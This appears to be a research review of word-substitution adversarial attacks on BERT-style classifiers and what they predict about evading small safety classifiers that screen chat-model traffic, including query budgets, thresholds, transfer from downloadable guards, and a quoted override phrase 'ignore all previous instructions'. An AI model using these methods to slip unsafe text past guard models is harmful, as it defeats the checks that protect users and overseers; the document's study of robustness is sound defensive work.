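# What earlier adversarial text attacks predict about evading small safety classifiers

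## How a small safety classifier works and what it means to evade one

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels text safe or unsafe. Companies use these classifiers to screen the messages people send to a chat model and the model's replies. A separate model that does this screening is called a guard model, and the chat model is called the protected model. Some guard models are themselves large language models with billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Small safety classifiers have fewer than about a billion, so they need little enough computing power to run on all traffic.

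Many small safety classifiers are derived from BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. Over about the next four years, other researchers found many ways to cause errors in BERT and related models by swapping words for synonyms, misspelling them or rephrasing whole sentences. They mostly used film reviews, news stories and other harmless text. There is disagreement about how far their results apply to the classifiers that now screen messages to chat models, and that disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how such a classifier works.

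### From a sentence to a label

One film review contains the fragment "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". A classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable processes this text in the same steps as a safety classifier would, and only the labels differ.

A tokeniser first splits the text into units, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, which include whole words and parts of words. Its tokeniser, WordPiece, starts at the front of a word, takes the longest entry that matches, then repeats this on the rest. Of the twelve words in the fragment, only "communicates" is missing from the vocabulary, so WordPiece splits it into "communicate" and "s". If no entry matches at some point, the entire word becomes a single "unknown" token, as Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* explains, and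 the classifier receives no information about how the word was spelled.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT), to which the model adds information about the token's position. In each of the twelve layers that follow, the model recalculates every token's vector using the vectors of all the other tokens, to the left and to the right. A model that works in both directions is called an encoder. A decoder, the design behind chat models, uses only the tokens to the left, which lets it write text one token at a time. BERT also places an extra token at the front of every text, and that token's final vector, *h*, serves as a summary of the whole text.

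In the design that *BERT* (2018) introduced, the last step uses a single added layer. It multiplies *h* by a table of weights *W*, which has a row for each label, and a standard function (softmax) turns the results into probabilities that add up to one. Training on labelled examples sets *W* and also adjusts all the layers below it.

The operator has to choose a threshold for this score. If σ(*x*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to "unsafe" on text *x*, and τ is the threshold, the classifier flags *x* when σ(*x*) ≥ τ. A text with a score of 0.62 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Operators usually set τ by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate, as *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) points out, and then accept the resulting detection rate. An evader therefore only has to bring a text's score just below τ, not make the text look innocent.

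The tokeniser is a weak point even without an attacker, because ordinary typos change how it splits words. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, replaced 5% of the characters in film reviews with neighbouring characters on the keyboard. In one example, "nature" became "natuee", which WordPiece splits into "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rather" became "rathee", which it splits into "rat" and "hee". A person can still read these words easily, but BERT receives different tokens, with different vectors. Its F1 score on the reviews (a combined measure of detection and false alarms that runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.93 to 0.79, even though the researchers had trained it on text with the same rate of errors.

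Newer small classifiers often start from ModernBERT, which *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced in versions of 149 and 395 million parameters. ModernBERT accepts up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512. Its tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which joins characters by learned merge rules, whereas BERT's WordPiece looks for the longest match in its vocabulary. The two methods can split the same word differently. With one toy vocabulary, WordPiece splits "hugs" into "hug" and "s", while byte-pair encoding gives "hu" and "gs". A misspelled word is still likely to break into odd pieces under either method, so the weakness may well persist in some form, but a particular typo may not do the same damage to both models.

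### Where the classifier sits, and why it is small

A guard model can screen prompts before they reach the protected model, or screen the responses the model produces. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, treated these as two separate tasks, reasoning that users mostly ask for information and chat models mostly supply it. Prompt Guard, an 86-million-parameter encoder that Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), screens only inputs, for attempts to override a chat model's instructions. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a compact encoder that can check both prompts and responses. The position matters to an evader, who can edit every letter of the prompt but has only indirect control over the response.

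Small models are appealing because they are fast and cheap. The production system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) runs its guard on every request and every response, and aims to finish 90% of calls in under 100 milliseconds. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compared a 150-million-parameter encoder with Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter language-model guard, on the same eight-GPU machine. The median delay for a batch of eight texts was 3.6 milliseconds for the encoder and 718 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4. The encoder processed about 185 times as many texts per dollar of hourly rent. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimates that a large language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as a specialised classifier.

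These ratios depend a good deal on which large guard one picks. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, measured 0.019 seconds per request for their 145-million-parameter encoder and 0.744 for WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion. But an 8-billion-parameter guard in the same comparison needed only 0.051 seconds. And the guard in *Persona Guardrail* is itself a language model, with a few billion parameters active at a time. Much of the difference comes from how many tokens a guard writes before it gives its verdict. Na puts the ratio of costs at roughly

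(*T* + 1) × (size of the language model ÷ size of the encoder),

where *T* is the number of tokens of written reasoning. With a hundred or so tokens of reasoning, the language model costs hundreds of times as much. With none, only the difference in size remains. So it is too simple to say that large guards are too slow to run on everything. Small encoders are cheaper, often by a wide margin, and some operators will pay for the larger model anyway.

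Llama Guard, the model that Inan and colleagues built, is a good example of the larger kind. It has 7 billion parameters, and its input contains a written policy with numbered categories of forbidden content, followed by the conversation to judge. It then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, in the second case, the categories that apply. The probability of that first word serves as the score, so a threshold works just as it does for an encoder. What the operator gains is flexibility. Rewriting the policy changes what the guard looks for, whereas a conventional encoder with a fixed set of labels needs new training. (The encoder of Minko and colleagues takes its labels as part of the input, which narrows this difference.)

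Many designs use both a small classifier and a larger guard. Jeon and colleagues recommend encoders as a first filter, and Minko and colleagues pass only uncertain cases on to a larger guard. That saves money, but if an edit leaves the small classifier confident and wrong, the edited text never reaches the larger guard.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Spam filters were the first text classifiers to face determined evaders, who misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. The success of such attacks depended on what the attacker could find out, and it still does. In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming found that adding random words got only 0.04% of altered messages past one filter. He also found that a sender who could learn which messages had arrived could use 10,000 attempts to identify a few words that let spam through.

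The later research needed a stricter definition of success. For Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, a text *X*′ is a valid adversarial example for an original text *X* if

*F*(*X*′) ≠ *F*(*X*) and Sim(*X*′, *X*) ≥ ε.

Here *F* is the classifier, Sim rates the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest similarity allowed. The attack must change the classifier's label while keeping the text close to the original. The classifier must also have labeled *X* correctly at first, because a text it already mislabels needs no attack.

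An adversarial example should be a text that the classifier gets wrong even though its correct label has not changed. The formula has no term for the *correct* label of *X*′, so it uses similarity between the two texts instead. Jin and colleagues computed similarity by turning both texts into vectors with another neural network and comparing the vectors' directions. If "worth seeing" and "hardly worth seeing" score as similar enough, an attack can count as successful even though the review's meaning changed and the classifier was right to change its answer.

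The definition fits safety screening awkwardly in two other ways. An evader benefits only when the classifier labels an unsafe message safe, while the film-review experiments counted errors in both directions. An evader also has no original text to stay close to, and cares instead whether the protected model still gives a useful answer.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the score responds to a small change in each token's vector. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), says these attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are useful mainly for testing the worst case. For guard models, the assumption that the attacker has the weights is often realistic. Inan and colleagues, Minko and colleagues, and Na all published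 their models, so anyone can download them.

A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the classifier's output. In a score-based attack, that output includes the score, so the attacker can delete one word at a time and see how far the score drops to find the words worth changing. In a label-only attack, the classifier returns only "safe" or "unsafe". This is much harder for the attacker, because most edits leave the label unchanged and so don't show whether they helped. NIST uses the term grey-box for attacks with partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

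In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for an edit without querying the target. They make an adversarial example against another model, perhaps a public one, and then try it on the target. Any of these attacks can also be adaptive, meaning the attacker knows the defence in place and designs the attack around it.

A chat product's user usually has close to label-only access, and often less, because a refusal may come from either the guard or the model it protects. Much of the early research assumed that attackers had more access. The attack by Jin and colleagues relied on BERT's scores and queried it an average of 1,134 times for each long film review.

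### Counting successes and failures

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 texts, of which 100 are unsafe. An attacker then edits the unsafe texts that the classifier caught. The counts below are invented to show how the usual measures relate.

| | Unsafe texts (100) | Safe texts (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 90 | 18 |
| Passed before the attack | 10 | 882 |
| Flagged after the attack | 27 | 18 |
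| Passed after the attack | 73 | 882 |

The *false negative rate* is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier passes as safe. The attack raises it from 10 in 100, or 10%, to 73%. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe texts that the classifier flags. It stays at 18 in 900, or 2%. The *attack success rate* counts only texts that the classifier got right before the attack. Of the 90 unsafe texts it caught, 63 now get through, or 70%. If 21 of those 63 also get past a second classifier that the attacker never queried, a third of them *transfer*. F1, the measure that most guard-model benchmarks report, combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flags that were correct. It falls from 0.87 to 0.37.

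Overall accuracy would hide most of this effect. It drops only from 97.2% to 90.9%, because most of the traffic is safe texts, which the attacker didn't change. In the film-review experiments, the attackers changed texts from both classes, so accuracy after the attack is informative and is easy to convert to an attack success rate. Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, which means the attack succeeded on 85% of the reviews BERT had originally classified correctly.

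They did so by changing 6.1% of the words. This share is the *perturbation rate*, and it is a better measure for word swaps than for typos. The misspelled fragment from Kumar and colleagues has errors in 4 of its 12 words, a perturbation rate of 33%, but only about one character in twenty is wrong and readers can still follow it.

There are three competing views of what the early experiments predict about evading the small classifiers that now screen chat traffic. One is that small classifiers are easy to evade, because changing a few words was enough to defeat BERT and today's encoders share its basic design. Another is that the early results were overstated, because many of the edited texts had lost their meaning or grammar and should not have counted as successes. The third is that real evaders face fewer constraints than the researchers assumed, since their edits can be clumsy and obvious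 as long as the protected model can still interpret the request.

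## The case that small classifiers break easily: word-substitution attacks

Those who think small classifiers are easy to evade argue that training teaches them to rely on a few telling words, because those words are often enough to get the label right. An attacker who finds those words can replace them with synonyms that have less effect on the label, and a human reader would hardly notice the change.

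*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a BERT classifier labelled the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" favourable with a score of 99%, then unfavourable with a score of 100% when "spotless" replaced "perfect". Longer texts seem to offer little protection. After attacking BERT on film reviews of about 215 words, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) concluded in *BERT-ATTACK* that the model tends to judge a long text "by only a few words".

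If that is right, the weakness has little to do with film reviews, and a safety classifier derived from BERT should also depend on a few words and fail when someone changes them.

### The scheme the attacks share

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published many programs that automate these swaps, and most follow similar steps. They rank the words of a text by their influence on the classifier's score and look up possible replacements for the most influential word. They discard replacements that break certain rules, such as keeping the same part of speech, and choose the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. If the label still hasn't changed, they go on to the next word.

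The ranking is there to avoid an impossible search. Suppose a text has *W* words and each has *T* possible replacements. Every word either stays or takes one of its replacements, so the number of edited versions is

(*T* + 1)^*W* − 1,

as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method*. For a 20-word review with 50 replacements per word, that comes to about 1.4 × 10^34. But the classifier's score shows whether a single swap helped, even when the label stays the same, so an attacker can improve the text one word at a time.

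The number of queries grows with *W* × *T* for a program that ranks the words once and works down the list, and with about *W*² × *T* for one that retests every position after every swap. On Yelp restaurant reviews, with one source of replacements, Yoo and colleagues found that ranking by deletion succeeded against BERT 91.9% of the time and used 364 queries per success. Retesting every position raised the success rate only to 93.2% and used 3,668 queries per success.

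### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is the attack that Jin and colleagues used against BERT, and it became the baseline for later attacks. It begins by deleting each word in turn. Let *F*_Y(*X*) be the classifier's score for the correct label *Y* on text *X*, and let *X*∖*w* be the text without the word *w*. The importance of *w* is

*I*(*w*) = *F*_Y(*X*) − *F*_Y(*X*∖*w*),

provided that the label stays the same. If deleting *w* changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the score of the new label. With only two labels the scores sum to one, so this rise equals the first term, and the rule simply doubles the importance of any word whose deletion changes the label by itself.

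In this example, which uses invented scores, a classifier gives the review "A charming little film with a slow start and a wonderful ending" a score of 0.94 for "favourable". Deleting single words has the effects below.

| Deleted word | Score for "favourable" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| charming | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| little | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| ending | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |
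| start | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.03 |

TextFooler drops very common words such as "a", "with" and "and" from the list, because changing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical. It then starts with the word at the top of the list, "wonderful".

To find replacements, it uses word vectors that other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It takes the 50 nearest words and drops any whose similarity to the original word falls below a minimum. (Jin and colleagues give this minimum as 0.7. The version that Morris and colleagues distribute uses 0.5, which lets in looser synonyms.) It then removes candidates with a different part of speech. Finally, it puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and removes it if the new sentence is not similar enough to the old one. The published algorithm compares each new version with the text just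 before the latest swap, so small departures from the original can add up.

Only the candidates that survive both filters go to the classifier. Suppose the lowest sentence similarity allowed is 0.84.

| Word | Candidate | Sentence similarity | Score for "favourable" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | wonderfully | not computed | not queried | Dropped: an adverb |
| wonderful | magical | 0.81 | not queried | Dropped: too dissimilar |
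| wonderful | marvellous | 0.97 | 0.90 | Passed over |
| wonderful | wondrous | 0.93 | 0.66 | Kept: lowest score |
| charming | delightful | 0.96 | 0.63 | Passed over |
| charming | quaint | 0.89 | 0.38 | Changes the label, but less similar |
| charming | cute | 0.92 | 0.47 | Kept: changes the label |

No replacement for "wonderful" changes the label, so TextFooler keeps the one that lowers the score most, "wondrous", and moves on to "charming". Both "cute" and "quaint" bring the score below 0.5. TextFooler picks "cute" because it keeps the sentence more similar to the original, even though "quaint" would lower the score further. The result is "A cute little film with a slow start and a wondrous ending", which the classifier labels unfavourable.

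The attack changed 2 of the 12 words, a perturbation rate of 17%. It made 18 queries: one for the original text, twelve for the deletions and five for candidates. Real runs test many more candidates. TextFooler averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words.

The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time and never goes back, so it might miss a pair of swaps that work only together. The number of swaps needed also depends on the threshold. If 0.94 were a safety classifier's score for "unsafe" and the operator had set the threshold at 0.7, the first swap would have been enough.

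### What the other attacks changed

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attack that does revisit its word choices. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The attack starts with 60 copies of the review and replaces one random word in each. To choose the replacement, it takes the word's eight nearest synonyms, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, and inserts the one that moves the score furthest towards the wrong label.

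Copies that come closer to fooling the classifier are more likely to become parents. A child takes each of its words at random from one of two parents, and the attack then replaces one of the child's words. The attack runs for up to 20 generations and counts as a failure if it needs to change more than 20% of the words.

Against an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word, the genetic search succeeded on 97% of film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one successful attack, Alzantot and colleagues changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot", along with a few other changes, and the classifier labelled the review favourable. Applying the same replacements greedily, without a population, succeeded on only 52%. But the population makes the attack slow, and later tests suggest it isn't worth the extra time. Yoo and colleagues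 compared the genetic search with beam search, a simpler method that keeps the eight best edited texts at each step. The genetic search used more queries in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in one.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes PWWS, an attack that takes its replacement words from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words and their synonyms. PWWS can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place name with another. It picks the most common name that never appears in texts with the correct label. It does not filter replacements by how similar the changed sentence is to the original.

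PWWS differs from TextFooler mainly in how it orders the words. It first finds the best replacement for every word and records the drop in score, Δ*P*. It then measures each word's saliency *S*, the drop when an "unknown" token takes the word's place, and ranks the words by

*H* = softmax(*S*) × Δ*P*.

A word thus comes first only if it matters to the classifier and has an effective synonym. TextFooler can waste its first edits on an important word that has no good replacement. In practice, though, the ranking depends mostly on Δ*P*. Saliency is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the softmax turns modest differences into nearly equal weights. For example, saliencies of 0.33 and 0.03 give weights that differ by a factor of only 1.35.

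PWWS cut an LSTM's accuracy on film reviews from 84.9% to 2.0% by changing 3.4% of the words. In one review, swapping "funny" for "laughable" was enough to change the classifier's label from favourable to unfavourable. The attack did much less damage to topic classifiers. A network that sorted news stories into four subjects still got 56.7% right after PWWS changed 16.8% of the words. Ren and colleagues did not test BERT.

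BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, uses a second copy of BERT to generate the replacements. BERT was originally trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, so unlike a list of synonyms, it can suggest words that fit a particular sentence. The attack leaves the original word visible, because if it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT would be as likely to suggest "dog" as "cat". The attack takes 48 suggestions per word and, for reviews, removes antonyms. Its other limits are loose. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists settings that require a sentence similarity of only 0.2 and let the attack change up to 40% of the words.

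BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) developed at about the same time, also uses BERT to suggest words, but it hides the original word and relies on stricter filters to preserve the meaning. Its more important innovation is inserting words as well as replacing them. On single-sentence film reviews, BAE reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1% by replacement alone, while TextFooler reduced it to 30.7%. With both replacement and insertion, BAE reduced it to 19.2%.

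In one example, BAE changed the review "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT labelled the new version negative, even though the attack had added praise. This is hard to explain if BERT processes text at all as people do.

### How well they worked on BERT

Li and colleagues compared three of the attacks on BERT classifiers. The TextFooler results come from Jin and colleagues, who had tested the attack on the same samples.

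| Texts and BERT's original accuracy | Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews, 90.9% | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| News by topic, 94.2% | Genetic | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
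| Real or fake news, 97.8% | Genetic | 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 |
| | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |

The genetic attack's figures for film reviews and fake news come from only 50 texts each. The other two attacks had 1,000.

The "few words" claim looks stronger when the percentages of changed words are converted to counts, because the count rises only slightly with text length. The topic stories average 43 words, the film reviews 215 and the fake-news articles 885. Multiplying these lengths by BERT-Attack's percentages gives roughly 7, 9 and 10 changed words.

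A larger model of the same kind didn't help much either. BERT-Attack cut BERT-Large's accuracy on film reviews from 98.2% to 12.4% by changing only 2.9% of the words.

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler easily made the fake-news classifier label real articles fake, but that making it label fake articles real was much harder. A publisher of fake news would need the harder change, as would someone trying to get harmful text past a safety classifier. Since the table counts errors in both directions, it makes the classifier look easier to evade than it was. Jin and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two directions or explain the difference. Perhaps any one of several suspicious features is enough for a "fake" label, so an attacker has to remove them all.

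### Do a few words really decide the label?

Jin and colleagues tested this by changing the same share of each text but choosing the words at random instead of by importance. BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the normal attack, and 80.8% on news topics, compared with 12.5%. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on which words the attacker changes.

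Other experiments show that attacks can also succeed by changing less important words. Li and colleagues ran BERT-Attack starting with the least influential words, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's accuracy still fell from 85.1% to 27.2%, with 15.0% of the words changed. The normal order reduced accuracy to 7.9% and changed only 8.8% of the words. Yoo and colleagues also tried replacing words in the Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms in random order. This succeeded 53.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% when they ranked the words by deletion.

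These results are compatible, because Jin and colleagues fixed the number of edits, while the other two groups let the attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. Ranking words by importance lets an attack succeed with fewer edits, but swaps of minor words also add up, so an attacker willing to make more of them can often skip the ranking. The claim that a few words decide the label is therefore too narrow, and making a classifier less sensitive to its most important words would not be enough to protect it.

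The set of allowed replacement words affects an attack's success more than the search method does. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with one search method and three sources of replacements, each with its own strict filters. The attack succeeded 33.7% of the time when it drew replacements from near neighbours among word vectors, much like TextFooler's. Success rose to 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet, a database that groups words by shared elements of meaning. With the word vectors, switching to the most query-intensive search they tried raised success only to 47.2% and took about a hundred times as many queries.

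The strictness of the filters has a similar effect. Hauser and colleagues used Morris and colleagues' software to run four attacks on the same BERT models.

| Attack | Success on news topics | Success on short Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE (replacement only) | 14.3% | 31.5% |

BAE and BERT-Attack draw on much the same pool of words, but BAE required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 and BERT-Attack only 0.2. An attack's success rate therefore depends as much on its rules as on the classifier. Whether edits under the looser rules kept the meaning is a separate dispute.

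### Attacks without scores

All five attacks need the classifier's scores. An attacker without them can try a transfer attack, which reuses edits made against a different model, but on film reviews these edits mostly failed. Jin and colleagues gave BERT a set of reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool a convolutional network, another older design. BERT labelled 90.2% of them correctly, almost the same as its 90.9% on ordinary reviews. Edits made against BERT had a small effect on the two older networks, which correctly labelled 84% to 85% of the edited reviews, compared with 89% to 90% of ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues call the transfer between models "moderate", which seems too strong for these reviews.

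Closely related models share more weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that the smaller BERT mislabelled 29% of the film reviews that BERT-Attack had edited to fool the larger one, and the larger mislabelled 14% of those edited to fool the smaller. When the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, more than half of the texts edited to fool either model fooled the other. The sentences in that task are much shorter than film reviews, so either the task or the length could explain the higher rates.

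These attacks also stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text barely across one model's decision boundary. This probably understates how well such attacks can transfer. PWWS usually changed about 4% of a film review's words, and it transferred slightly less well than rival attacks that changed more. When Ren and colleagues had every attack change 10% of the words, PWWS transferred best.

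An attacker who can't see a classifier's scores can also work from its labels alone. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that first replaces words at random, in up to 30% of positions, until the label changes. It then puts original words back, starting with those that most increase the text's similarity to the original, and stops before the label would change back. A genetic algorithm then improves the remaining substitutions. Because the search begins with a text that already fools the classifier, the attacker can learn from each "safe" or "unsafe" label whether a word can go back. Hiding the scores therefore makes an attack harder but does not fully protect a classifier that the attacker can keep querying.

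### What the view predicts for safety classifiers

Every classifier in these experiments dates from 2020 or earlier, but the attacks are still in use. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) used TextFooler and BERT-Attack to test BERT and two other models, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) develops the genetic approach further. These attacks work better on some kinds of text than on others. In *WADBERT* (2026), which describes a BERT-based detector of attacks on websites, TextFooler was the least successful of five methods, apparently because near synonyms make poor substitutes in web requests.

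ModernBERT, a newer encoder, has shown some of the same weakness. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested it as a detector of AI-written text. After synonym replacement, it still ranked AI-written text above human writing most of the time (0.962, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But against a mixture of word-level edits, with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught only 53% of the AI-written texts.

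There is also evidence that safety classifiers react to individual words. *GLiGuard* reviews a sample of its classifier's mistakes and attributes many of them to "surface-level lexical cues". A phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" triggered a flag even when the request that followed was harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) designs its training data around this problem. For each category of harmful text, it lists the words that also have legitimate uses and trains the classifier on safe texts containing them. "Accelerant", for instance, appears both in discussions of arson and in fire investigators' reports.

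Some small guards have this problem less than others. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports strong results on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and concludes that its guard takes context into account.

All this evidence concerns false alarms, but evasion depends on a classifier missing unsafe texts. A classifier that flags every text containing "kill" might still recognise a threat that doesn't contain the word, and one that passes the Python question might still miss a threat in unusual vocabulary. Over-flagging makes it more plausible that a classifier depends on particular words, but testing whether it fails without them requires editing unsafe texts.

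If this view is correct, an attacker who can read a small safety classifier's scores should be able to get most flagged messages of ordinary length past it by changing about ten words, using a few hundred queries. A somewhat larger encoder should resist little better. The attack should work less well if unsafe text resembles fake news, where getting fake articles classified as real was harder than the reverse.

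The attacker's success then depends largely on whether they can obtain the classifier. Edits made against an unrelated model should rarely work, but edits made against a related one, such as another classifier trained from the same public encoder, should sometimes work, perhaps for 14% to 29% of texts if the film-review results are a guide. An operator who deploys a downloadable guard unchanged loses this protection, because the attacker can query their own copy as often as they like, and any edit that evades it will also evade the deployed guard at the same threshold.

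## The case that the early results were overstated: did the edited text keep its meaning?

In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from favourable to unfavourable, which counted as a success under the attack's own criteria. But most readers would say the new label was correct, because the edit had changed the review's meaning.

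Sceptics believe that many of the early successes were like this one. They argue that the attacks' filters let through replacements that changed the meaning, and that BERT holds up fairly well against edits that keep it. The motorbike example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which tested the argument by asking people to read the edited texts.

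### Stricter filters, fewer successes

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against an LSTM. They showed ten crowd workers each edited text beside the original, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. The grammar checker LanguageTool also found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

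They then used further ratings to set tighter limits. They chose a minimum similarity of 0.90 between a word and its replacement, based on ratings of single word pairs. The version of TextFooler they tested used 0.5. They then applied the 0.90 limit to generate texts at five levels of sentence similarity, and chose 0.98 as the minimum because workers on average agreed that edits at that level preserved the meaning. This number isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's minimum because they used a different sentence encoder. They also rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error.

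The attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply. The last two columns give the rate with one of the new limits removed and the others kept.

| Texts | TextFooler | All stricter limits | No word limit | No sentence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |

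The word limit clearly caused most of the drop in success, and a more thorough search could not make up for it. When Morris and colleagues gave the genetic search the same strict limits on short film reviews, it succeeded 12.0% of the time and used about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 queries for TextFooler's search.

Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare each new version of a text with the original instead of the previous version, without changing either similarity limit. This small correction cut the attack's success rate against BERT from 85% to 25% on news topics and from 90% to 49% on short Yelp reviews.

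It is less clear whether 0.90 and 0.98 are the right limits. Morris and colleagues chose them by average ratings, and Hauser and colleagues object that many swaps below such limits are perfectly good. Morris and colleagues' own examples support this objection. They printed ten randomly chosen attempts on short film reviews. TextFooler succeeded in nine and the stricter attack in one. Some of the nine are as bad as the sceptics say. For example, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". But in another, "a passable date film" became "a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction changed from unfavourable with 99.1% confidence to favourable with 86.6% confidence. That looks like a real mistake by BERT, and the attack failed on this review under the stricter limits.

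So the 5% to 14% in the table probably underestimates how often a meaning-preserving edit exists. Its accuracy also depends on filters that have their own problems.

### Why the replacements were so poor

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the attacks' lists of replacement words. PWWS, for example, uses the word database WordNet. For "recommend" as used in the review "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym. It lists "urge" for a different sense, as in recommending that someone stay at home. PWWS doesn't distinguish the two senses, so it may produce "I highly urge it".

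Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news stories and found that only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one. The word vectors that TextFooler uses to find replacements did worse by this measure. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.2 were synonyms in the right sense and 27 had no relation to the word listed in WordNet. WordNet misses some fair replacements, but most of the candidates were unsuitable.

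The filters don't reliably catch bad candidates. Chiang and Lee found that swapping words for their antonyms lowered sentence similarity by about as much as swapping them for synonyms. Similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher even when up to ten words in a story were replaced with random common words, and many attacks set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

Chiang and Lee also found a weakness in the stricter attack of Morris and colleagues. A different form of the same word ("film" and "films") often scores as more similar to the original than a true synonym does, so requiring a high similarity score favours changes to word endings. Many of these changes are ungrammatical, and LanguageTool misses most of the errors. When Chiang and Lee deliberately broke an average of 4.4 verbs in each news story, LanguageTool reported only about one error per story. The stricter attack's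 output therefore still contained bad grammar, although the official count of new errors was zero. However, a wrong verb ending seldom changes what a sentence means to a reader.

### The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks were invalid

Hauser and colleagues made the strongest numerical claim on the sceptics' side. They took 100 pairs of original and replacement words from each of four attacks on BERT, and ten crowd workers judged each pair without context. For another 100 pairs per attack, five workers saw each swap in an 11-word excerpt with the changed word highlighted. They rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

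| Attack | Average, words alone | Above 5, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

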